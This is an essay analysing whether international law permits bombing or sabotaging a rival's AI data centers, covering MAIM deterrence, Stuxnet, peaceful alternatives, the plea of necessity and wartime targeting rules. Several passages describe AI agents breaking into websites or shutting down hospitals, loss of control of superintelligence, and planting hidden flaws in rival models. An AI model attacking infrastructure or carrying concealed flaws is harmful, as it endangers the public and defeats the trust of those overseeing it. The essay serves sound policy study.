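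On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the US-China dialogue on AI. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week after Bessent's speech, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel between the two countries or what would happen after an alert.

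The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal mainly with accidents and attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

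In a case like Chan's, the channel could be the best alternative to force. If a company's agents are attacking hospitals abroad without its government's approval, that government may be willing to switch them off within hours, and bombing the data center before calling would be very hard to justify. The channel is much less useful with a government that is deliberately training a model its rival fears. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, though he thought dialogue could help both sides understand the risks.

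Getting no reply to an alert would be some evidence that peaceful means were failing, but it would be weaker evidence if neither side had yet decided who should answer alerts.

### Inspections and chip controls

Barnett and Scher want governments to build what they call an Off Switch, the technical and legal means to monitor dangerous AI development and halt it. Much of their agenda consists of open research questions, such as how governments could check that known chips are not being used to violate a halt. A state facing a crisis next month therefore could not rely on such a system.

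A narrower arrangement might be ready sooner. Suppose two governments agree that one data center will use no more than a tenth of its normal power for ninety days, while foreign observers read its electricity meters. The observers would not know what the chips were computing, but a large training run could not continue there at near full speed. That would delay the run at that site by about three months without any deaths. The owner could move the run elsewhere, as it could after a strike.

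Export controls already exist, and they can slow a program without force. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers among the points where a state can weaken a rival's AI effort, and it includes economic coercion and diplomacy among the means. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety defend threats to sabotage rival AI projects, but they also write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. If they are right, cutting off the supply might gain as much time as a strike, which weakens the case for bombing.

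Export controls do not affect chips already installed, so they would not stop a training run that is nearly finished. They are also much more useful to Washington than to Beijing, because American companies design the leading AI chips. Last resort may therefore require more of the United States, which has more alternatives to try. An American government that was still approving chip sales to a rival would find it especially hard to claim that only bombing could slow that rival.

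### The Security Council and its veto

Each of the Security Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto its enforcement decisions. Neither country would let the Council order a halt to its own AI program, so a state that feared either program could reasonably say that it had no way to get a binding order. The Council might still act against a program in a country that has no veto and no permanent member willing to use one on its behalf.

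A Security Council veto closes one peaceful route, but it does not give a state the right to use force, and the state would still have to try the other routes. When the Council is deadlocked, the UN General Assembly can take up the matter under a procedure it adopted in 1950, but it can only recommend measures. Going to the Council would still create part of the record that AI lacks, and Israel's failure to do so before it bombed Osirak counted against it.

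### Preparing for the attack

Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. He would combine the promise with good intelligence gathering, continued investment in AI and, above all, preparations to withstand AI-enabled attacks. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at almost every mental task, to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would give states time to adapt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, similarly recommends making the United States more resilient rather than trying to restrict the pace of AI progress.

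These strategies are not legal opinions, but they bear on last resort because a state that can protect itself at home has less need to bomb anyone. Preparation takes from hours, for a software patch, to years, for rebuilding a power grid's controls. A government could show that preparation would be futile with evidence that a particular attack would get through every defence it could build in time.

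Last resort is hardest to show when the feared attack is one that disables a state's nuclear arsenal, which is the attack governments fear most. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Oscar Delaney notes that states can keep nuclear command systems cut off from outside networks. He thinks even an early superintelligence might fail to disable a whole arsenal, leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. If Delaney is right, a nuclear power already has strong protection, and a small state without nuclear weapons or allies might reach the point of last resort sooner because it lacks that protection.

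### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable its projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argued that powerful states would do this anyway, and that clear rules would make it less dangerous.

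Hendrycks and Khoja start from the fear that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could develop weapons that overwhelm every other state, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals could not trust a promise to use it peacefully, so they would try to disable the project before it was finished. A state that expects this has less reason to race. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that this arrangement, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), does not depend on retaliation, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

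The threats escalate in steps, starting with espionage to learn how far a rival has got. If states see a dangerous project, they can covertly sabotage training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and then physically attack data centers or their power supply. The last step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step is meant to show growing alarm and give the rival a chance to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to discuss limits with each other and accept inspections.

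### Is a ladder of escalation a last resort?

Most of the milder measures on the escalation ladder are hostile acts, not peaceful means, so trying them first does not make bombing a last resort. Sabotaging two training runs does not show that talks would fail, and it may make talks less likely. The discussions and inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend are peaceful means, but a state that offered both and was refused would still need evidence of an actual or imminent armed attack before it could bomb.

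Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a rival that protects its data centers and ignores milder sabotage and demands for transparency would give "ample confirmation" of its "belligerent intentions". This does not follow, because a government whose data centers are under attack has an obvious defensive reason to protect them. Mazarr recommends that the United States itself hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody can disable it in a first strike.

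Deterrence raises a further legal problem, because the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as force. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful, but it declined to rule on the policy of nuclear deterrence. A state may therefore warn that it will defend itself if a rival attacks. A threat to bomb a data center because the rival is training a large model is much harder to justify as self-defence, since there is no armed attack to answer.

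Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that resisting it is self-defence. They admit that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave escalation, but expect attitudes to change as governments understand the danger. The law may also change if enough states accept such strikes. For now, Hendrycks and Khoja are arguing for a new rule, which would have to overcome the same opposition as the last-window test.

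### Red lines, visibility and recovery

Critics doubt that states could know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest one red line, the point at which large numbers of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that gives its author's own view, objects that this is about as late as anyone could wait. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Even developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know less.

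Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact lines. They write that no rival has brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly what would trigger which response. They also think that fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react.

Being vague about what would trigger a strike may help to deter a rival, but it makes the strike harder to justify legally. Necessity is supposed to be objective, so an attacker has to be able to say what made force necessary on the date it struck. Vagueness also makes peaceful means harder to use, because the rival cannot comply with a limit it does not know.

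*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that states would find it harder to watch one another's progress than supporters of MAIM admit. MIRI also sees the case for MAIM as circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening attacks but need the inspections to know when to threaten. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for signs of danger and may misread them.

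Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to the question of which strategy is safest, but a government that has to justify a particular strike still needs evidence about its target, however common such uncertainty may be.

The critics also think programs would recover. According to MIRI, developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. In the war games its author had seen or studied, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, which slowed both sides without stopping either. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

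Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might carry on, but they think the threat would still push it towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection. They hope delay will hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can verify limits.

MIRI's author suspects that the threat of delay would be too weak to deter a state that expects to gain world dominance. MAIM might have to include threats against targets beyond the project, even some unrelated to AI. That would make the policy much harder to call self-defence, because bombing an unrelated factory to deter AI research is punishment, whereas disabling a project that is about to direct an attack can help to avert the attack.

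Delaney roughly estimates the chance that MAIM would work. Assuming the United States leads in AI, he gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's judgements, and they describe the whole confrontation rather than a single strike. But they suggest that even someone who finds the logic of MAIM strong should not count on it to gain six months.

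### Stuxnet and sabotage without bombs

Sabotage can sometimes delay a program without killing anyone. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, changed the speed of Iranian centrifuges at Natanz while the operators saw normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted responsibility.

The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in December 2010 that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, which is consistent with MIRI's statement that the worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In 2012 David Sanger reported in The New York Times that internal American estimates put the delay at eighteen months to two years. However, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka found that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during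 the period when the worm was supposed to have done its damage, and she thought that any setback was temporary.

The two views can be partly reconciled, because Iran's capacity could have grown and still been smaller than it would have been without the worm. But the officials' estimate is right only if Iran was on course for much faster growth, which nobody outside Iran could observe. Officials who knew about the operation may also have had reason to judge it favorably. The evidence better supports a real but modest loss of centrifuges than a two-year delay.

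If the officials were right, Stuxnet caused a longer delay than the 2025 strikes, which seem to have added roughly six months. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, but the comparison still shows why a government has to consider sabotage before bombing.

AI developers may recover from sabotage faster than Iran did, since they can restart a spoiled training run from a checkpoint. But they may lose time if they stop trusting their own systems. Delaney suggests that China could make the United States reluctant to use American models for military purposes by inserting hidden flaws in them, or merely by claiming to have done so. If the claim were false, engineers might spend weeks looking for damage that did not exist.

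Suppose bombing has an 80 per cent chance of delaying a model by four months, and covert sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of the same delay. If a failed attempt causes no delay, the expected delays are 3.2 and 2.4 months. Bombing gains about three and a half more weeks on average, and those weeks would have to justify the extra deaths and the greater risk of war. If sabotage were just as likely to work, bombing would fail the test of necessity, because the state could get the same delay with less harm.

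Sabotaging a data center needs a legal justification, just as bombing it does. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats those that damage or destroy objects as uses of force. Some of the experts who worked on it thought Stuxnet was serious enough to be an armed attack. If a state has a right of self-defence, that right can cover sabotage as well as bombing, and necessity favours sabotage as the milder option. If no attack is under way or imminent, the state has no such right and may do neither. It also cannot justify bombing on the grounds that sabotage would have been illegal, since bombing is at least as clear a breach of the ban on force.

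### Could the plea of necessity excuse it?

A state with no right of self-defence might plead necessity. The International Law Commission set out the conditions for this plea in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts often use as a guide to customary law. The act must be "the only way" to meet the peril, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the state it harms. The plea also fails if the state making it helped to create the danger.

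The plea of necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm such as the ban on force, so it is almost certainly unavailable for bombing a data center. It might cover sabotage that falls below the level of force, such as briefly blocking a site's internet connection, but the act must be "the only way" to meet the danger, which is a very strict test. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, the plea fails if any lawful method is available, even one that costs more or is less convenient. The option of strengthening defences at home or cutting chip exports could therefore rule it out.

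The International Court of Justice applied these conditions in 1997, after Hungary had abandoned a dam project on the Danube that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. Hungary feared for its water supply and environment. The judges found the dangers too uncertain and thought Hungary had other ways to deal with them, but they accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. This helps a government that fears a superintelligence several years away only if it can show that the harm is certain, and experts disagree about whether such a system would bring anyone dominance. Two states racing to build the same technology would also find it hard to deny that they had helped create the danger.

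### Countermeasures need a prior breach

A state may take countermeasures without an emergency, but only after the other state has broken international law. Training a powerful model breaks no general rule. If a rival has already used its AI systems to interfere unlawfully in another country's power grid, the victim may take countermeasures to make the rival stop interfering, but not to slow all the rival's AI research. The countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and not involve force.

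Iran's case was different because the Security Council had ordered the country to stop enriching uranium in 2006 and it had refused, so Stuxnet's makers could point to a prior breach. They would have had more trouble with the rule that countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible, since nobody can restore a wrecked centrifuge. Sabotage of an AI program could be easier to reverse. Locking engineers out of a data center for a month does no permanent damage if the attacker then returns control, though deleting the only copy of a model's weights does.

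Before taking a countermeasure, a state must normally call on the other state to stop breaching international law, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, although it may act first when its rights urgently need protection. Covert sabotage fits badly with these steps, because a government is under no pressure to obey the law if its engineers think the fault is an accident.

If the United States and China agreed to limits on training and one of them breached those limits, the other would have grounds for countermeasures. It could, for example, suspend chip deliveries it had promised under the same agreement and resume them once the rival complied.

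## Could a strike that buys only months be necessary?

A strike that delays an AI program by only a few months can be necessary, but only if an armed attack is under way or about to begin and the delay helps to stop or prevent it. Most strikes that governments might consider would fail this test regardless of the length of the delay, because the rival is building a capability and is not attacking anyone.

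Three invented cases show how the test works. In each, the government has to establish that an attack is under way or imminent, that no peaceful measure would avert it, and that the strike would help. It also needs a use for the time it gains. This is not a separate legal condition, but a temporary delay can often help avert the attack only if the government uses the time.

### An unfinished run with no copy elsewhere

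Suppose a state is four months into a six-month training run. It fears spies, so it keeps every checkpoint in the same building as the chips, and a neighbour has found the building. If a strike destroyed the building, and the state had to wait three months for new chips and then repeat four months of work, the model would arrive seven months late.

The strike would still be unlawful. Nobody can attack with a model that does not work yet, and training one is not an armed attack. Even Schmitt's last-window test would not justify the strike, because nothing suggests that the owner has decided to attack. The neighbour also has two months to try peaceful means, such as demanding a pause, offering to accept the same limits itself, or proposing that observers read the site's electricity meters.

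Now suppose the run is a week from finishing, and the neighbour intercepts an order to turn the model against its power grid on the day training ends, an attack that would kill thousands of people. Governments that accept anticipatory self-defence could call this attack imminent, and some that require an attack to have begun might agree, because the preparations are so advanced. A week is long enough for a direct demand and an emergency meeting of the Security Council. The neighbour would have to try both unless it could show that the owner would respond by attacking sooner or copying the weights. If both failed, destroying the run would avert the planned attack, and the neighbour could use the following months to protect its grid.

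The order accounts for nearly all the difference between these two versions. With it, the neighbour could defend a strike that gained only six weeks, provided its engineers could secure the grid in that time, but it could not defend even a strike that gained a year if there were no such order.

### A finished model with copies at other sites

Suppose a state is using a finished model to shut down a neighbour's hospitals and water pumps, and enough people are dying for this to count as an armed attack. The model runs in one data center, and its owner keeps copies of the weights at five other sites. Imminence is not at issue because the attack is under way. The neighbour need not negotiate if talks cannot stop the attack in time, but before striking it should try any quick defence, such as disconnecting the pumps from outside networks.

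The copies make it hard to show that bombing would help. If the owner has suitable chips at another site, it could load a copy there and resume the attack within hours. A ten-hour interruption would still help if engineers needed eight hours to disconnect the pumps safely, but if they needed three weeks, the attack would resume long before they finished.

The neighbour might then argue that it had to hit several sites, but it would need evidence that each one had the chips and connections to continue the attack. A site that only stores the model's weights cannot run it, and destroying one of six copies achieves nothing. So a strike on the chips may have a defensive effect, but a strike meant to erase the weights does not.

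Some of the copies may be in countries that have no part in the attack. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that states at war may feel compelled to hit data centers in neutral countries, because military cloud services cross borders. Before using force on the territory of a state that had not attacked it, the neighbour would normally have to ask that state to shut the service down.

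If the owner of a copied model is not attacking anyone, the strike fails for the same reason as a strike on a training run. It would also gain less time.

### A sanctioned state that cannot replace its chips

Suppose a state bought one large cluster of advanced chips before export controls took effect and can now smuggle in only a few more chips. A single raid on the cluster might set its AI program back by years.

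Russia is the nearest real example. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University in Finland, explains that Russian law requires companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country, and that sanctions have made foreign services hard to use. The law and the sanctions have concentrated critical work in a few domestic data centers. Russia has 4.2 gigawatts of data center capacity, but much of it mines cryptocurrency and cannot host government or financial services. Ukraine moved its core government systems to American cloud providers in the first months of the full-scale invasion, so DIESL considers Russia more exposed.

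A strike on a sanctioned state needs the same proof of an armed attack as any other strike, because the length of the delay it would cause is not evidence that an attack is coming. The governments that imposed the sanctions can argue that a strike is a last resort because they have already tried economic pressure. But the export controls are the reason a strike would gain years, and they would keep slowing the program without any bombing. The attacker would have to show that the chips already installed are enough for the attack it fears.

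If it could show that, and the attack was imminent, this strike would gain more time than either of the others. Years are long enough to rebuild a power grid's controls or negotiate a treaty. But the strike would probably also do more harm to civilians, because hospitals and banks would have no foreign backups to switch to. DIESL reports that the outages after the strikes on Yandex affected glucose monitors and airport websites, and that taxi and delivery apps failed in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. In 2025, roughly 11 per cent of public-sector domains in Tajikistan appeared to use Yandex for email. An attacker would have to include such harm when assessing proportionality.

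### If there would be no later chance to act

The best argument for striking before an attack is imminent is that some capabilities might be so sudden and decisive that the victim never gets another chance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, perhaps with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy their critical infrastructure, but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear retaliation, perhaps because its AI could find all its rivals' submarines and mobile missile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues think the mere pursuit of such power could "tempt rivals to act before their window closes".

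Their argument is about strategy, but a lawyer could build on it. The imminence requirement is based on the assumption that a threatened state will have some time to notice a coming attack and respond, because missiles have to be fuelled and fleets have to sail. If a finished AI system could disable a country's forces in minutes, the country might see no sign of an attack until it could no longer defend itself. Requiring it to wait would then take away its right of self-defence in practice. Wilmshurst's wording about "further delay" fits this case better than it fits most nuclear programs, since a state whose rival has just built a bomb can usually still deter its use. Setting the AI program back by even a few months would help, because the state would keep its defences for that time.

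The claim faces serious objections. A rival's ability to defeat everyone does not mean it has decided to attack anyone, and most governments reject a rule under which capability alone justifies force. The claim also depends on a disputed forecast about a technology nobody has seen. If two countries were both close to such a system, each could claim the right to bomb the other, and it is hard to see how both could be acting in self-defence.

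Hendrycks and colleagues mention two precedents from the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack took place, and neither the Soviet Union nor China ever used a nuclear weapon in war. In hindsight, the people who thought they had to act before it was too late were wrong. But this offers limited reassurance, because fear of retaliation may have kept the peace, and a strategic monopoly would remove that fear.

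The argument for a strike that gains only months would be most persuasive for a country without nuclear weapons whose rival had announced plans to conquer it, refused every inspection and kept the only copy of a decisive model in one building. Even in that case, most governments' reading of Article 51 would forbid a strike until an attack was imminent, but many people would find that hard to accept. The country would also need a way to use the months it gained, because the rival would probably keep a second copy from then on, which would make another strike less effective.

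### What extra months are worth

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much a delay can achieve, though it is not a legal test. Suppose a peaceful remedy, such as an inspection agreement or a completed defence, would remove the danger completely and has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each month. The chance that it arrives during *n* extra months is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 6 per cent for a delay of 1.2 months, 19 per cent for four months and 46 per cent for twelve.

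Suppose that, without a strike, the risk that the rival will eventually attack is 10 per cent. This figure already allows for any remedy that would arrive before the program is finished. A strike that only postponed the program by four months would cut the risk to 10 × 0.81, or about 8.1 per cent.

But a strike may also make the rival more determined to attack, as the Osirak raid probably made Iraq more determined to build a bomb. The strike makes the country safer only if *r* × 0.95ⁿ is less than 10 per cent, where *r* is the risk after the strike, before counting the chance that a remedy arrives in the *n* extra months. So *r* has to stay below about 10.6 per cent for a delay of 1.2 months, 12.3 per cent for four months and 18.5 per cent for twelve. If a strike that gains 1.2 months raises the risk from 10 to 11 per cent, a change too small for any intelligence agency to measure, it leaves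 the country in more danger.

The table shows how high *r* can go before the strike backfires, for different monthly chances of a remedy.

| Monthly chance of a remedy | 1.2 extra months | 4 extra months | 12 extra months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.2% | 10.8% | 12.7% |
| 5% | 10.6% | 12.3% | 18.5% |
| 10% | 11.3% | 15.2% | 35.4% |

If diplomacy is going well, the benefit of a year's delay can outweigh considerable provocation, but a delay of about five weeks can outweigh very little in any scenario.

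These figures assume that bombing does not affect the chance of a remedy, which favours the case for a strike, because talks may stop and inspectors may leave. Suppose the program is six months from completion and the strike halves the monthly chance of a remedy from 5 to 2.5 per cent. Without the strike, the chance of a remedy in time is about 26 per cent. With a strike that delays the program by four months, the chance is about 22 per cent over the ten months left. The strike would have to delay the program by more than six months to offset the damage to diplomacy.

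A monthly percentage is useful to a government that hopes a solution will emerge during the delay. A government with a definite plan, such as finishing a defence that needs five more weeks of work, should instead check whether the delay is long enough to carry it out.

The strike itself also does harm. Suppose the attack would kill 100,000 people, so a 10 per cent risk means 10,000 expected deaths. A four-month delay with no provocation would prevent about 1,850 of them. Suppose also that the strike kills 20 people and has a 2 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 50,000, or 1,020 expected deaths in total. On average, the strike then prevents more deaths than it causes. If it also raises *r* to 11 per cent, it prevents only about 1,040 deaths, and the benefit almost disappears. A delay of 1.2 months would prevent only about 600 deaths even with no provocation, so that strike would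 cause more deaths than it prevented.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing AI infrastructure far from population centers. That would reduce the immediate deaths, but in this example those are only 20 of the 1,020 expected deaths. Nearly all the expected harm comes from the risk of war.

A favourable result in this model would not make a strike lawful. A government that estimates the risk of attack at 10 per cent cannot meet even Schmitt's last-window test, no matter how much time it expects a strike to gain.

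### What backups mean for targets in wartime

Ukraine did not have to show that an attack was imminent before it bombed Yandex's data centers, because Russia had already invaded. During a war, the law of armed conflict limits what each side may hit. An object is civilian unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

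Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, about Iran's attacks in March 2026, argues that hitting a center that holds military data still offers a definite military advantage when other centers hold copies, but only a limited one. This affects proportionality, which under the law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If the enemy can easily recover its data, the advantage of hitting one center is probably minimal, so even moderate civilian harm could make the attack unlawful.

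Destroying a data center can have little effect. In September 2026, a Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data center belonging to the hosting company MiroHost, but only about one client in twenty suffered. According to Interfax-Ukraine's translation of a Scientific American article, this was because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

UNIDIR, by contrast, says without giving a reason that lawyers must assess military advantage without regard to backups. The two views may be compatible if UNIDIR means only that backups do not turn a military target into a civilian one, which Just Security accepts. But an attacker who could also ignore backups when weighing military advantage against civilian harm could justify heavy civilian losses by the destruction of data the enemy still had. Just Security's approach better fits a rule based on the advantage an attacker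 actually expects.

According to Just Security, damaging a center with advanced processors that run, update and train military AI may offer a considerable advantage. But the center must be in military use now or due for such use later. Even in wartime, a state could not bomb a center merely because engineers once trained a model there that the enemy has since deployed.

An attacker must also know what it is hitting. Iranian state television said that Iran attacked Amazon's data centers "to identify the role" they played in supporting the enemy. Just Security objects that an attacker must identify a military target before it attacks and, in case of doubt, must treat the site as civilian. There was no public evidence that any army was using those centers. The United States generally requires cloud companies to keep its government data inside the country or on its bases, though a military might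 use a nearby center to run AI tools faster.

### Buildings that serve soldiers and civilians

Many data centers serve both military and civilian users. The United States and Israel treat such a building as a single military target, so they do not count damage to the civilian servers inside it when they assess proportionality. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts that damage, and in its view an attacker would also have to use a cyber operation instead of a bomb if that could cut off the military users with less harm.

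The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* divides the target further, assessing the building, the servers and the data separately. It says power and cooling equipment is unlikely to be a military target by nature unless it is an integral part of military infrastructure. These distinctions are easier to apply to a cyberattack than to a drone strike, which can start a fire that spreads to civilian racks.

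Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, reach the strictest conclusion, that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centers. They argue that a physical attack on a shared center may be indiscriminate because it cannot be limited to particular servers, and that hospitals, water supplies and humanitarian agencies may depend on the same machines. They call Iran's attacks on Amazon likely war crimes, but lacked the information to judge the American and Israeli attacks of 5 March, which hit at least two data centers in Tehran. Their general rule is probably too broad, because they also accept that a center may be a lawful target if it is in a military area or processes data for military operations. But it is a sensible starting point for a commercial center whose users the attacker has not identified.

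### Russian and Ukrainian justifications

Russia has mostly claimed that its targets served the Ukrainian army. Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026), from Russian state media, reports the Defence Ministry's claim that two Kyiv centers handled data for Ukrainian forces. Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* reports that Russia also said military intelligence used a site owned by the telecoms company Datagroup. A drone attack on a data center in Kyiv's business district killed four people in the area, and the wider campaign left about 100,000 households without internet access.

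If the Russian claims are true, the sites may well have been lawful targets, though Russia would still have had to weigh the civilian harm. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, rejected the claims and said that people rely on these networks for missile and drone warnings, so the infrastructure is "not a military target". A site can serve both military and civilian purposes, so his point does not settle whether the sites were lawful targets. But people could die without the warnings, and that risk would count heavily in any assessment of proportionality.

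Ukraine has given several reasons for its strikes on Russian data centers. Russi writes in *Data Center Strikes* that they were meant to disrupt Russian military planning and communications, which would be a proper military aim if the sites provided those services. She also quotes a senior official as saying that the Ukrainians wanted to show Russia that "both sides can play in this game". President Volodymyr Zelensky called one of the strikes a symmetrical response, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian drones strike two Yandex data centers in Russia*, but retaliation does not make a civilian building a military target.

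Zelensky also said that the attacks had made it "easier to breathe" on social media by reducing Russian bot activity, according to CNA's *Ukraine’s drone strikes on Russian data centres*. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia* reports that independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes had directly disrupted Russian disinformation. Such disruption would not have helped Ukraine's legal case much. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of armed conflict, said that hosting bots or propaganda accounts does not make a data center a lawful target, but storing military intelligence or running military AI might.

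Ukraine's strikes on warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries in July 2026, which killed eight employees, had already raised the question of whether a state may target a whole company. Schmitt discussed the strikes in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*. According to the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*, he holds that an attacker must assess each site separately and that economic or psychological gains do not count as military advantage. By that standard, evidence that one Yandex site served the army would not justify hitting another, nor would a general wish to hold back Russian AI or damage the Russian economy.

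In *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, Milanovic and Schmitt (2026) examined both countries' justifications. ANNA News, a partisan Russian outlet, reported their view that Ukraine's strikes may have been unlawful because Kyiv had not shown that the sites had a military use. The outlet had an obvious interest in presenting their analysis as a criticism of Ukraine.

### Why a lawful target does not justify starting a war

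The law of armed conflict applies equally to the state that started a war and the state defending itself. Just Security therefore analyses Iran's choice of targets without deciding whether Iran had any right to attack the Emirates and Bahrain. Equal rules are practical because nearly every government at war claims to be the victim. If the duty to spare civilians depended on which side was in the right, each government would interpret the rule in its own favour.

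Russia could lawfully hit a Ukrainian data center that was directing artillery fire, but its invasion would still be unlawful. Similarly, suppose a state bombs a rival's military AI center in peacetime and plans the raid so carefully that no civilian is hurt. It may have followed every targeting rule and still have committed aggression, because no armed attack had made force necessary.

The standards also differ in how much a strike has to achieve. In an existing war, disabling a center for two weeks may give a definite advantage, for example by interrupting the enemy's targeting system during an offensive. The commander does not have to show that the pause will end the war or that negotiators have run out of options. A government deciding whether to start a war has to show that force is needed to avert an armed attack, and interrupting a rival's research for two weeks would almost never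 avert one.

The attacker also gains no justification if the rival then uses its data centers to fight back. Some of those centers will become lawful targets, but only because of the attack.
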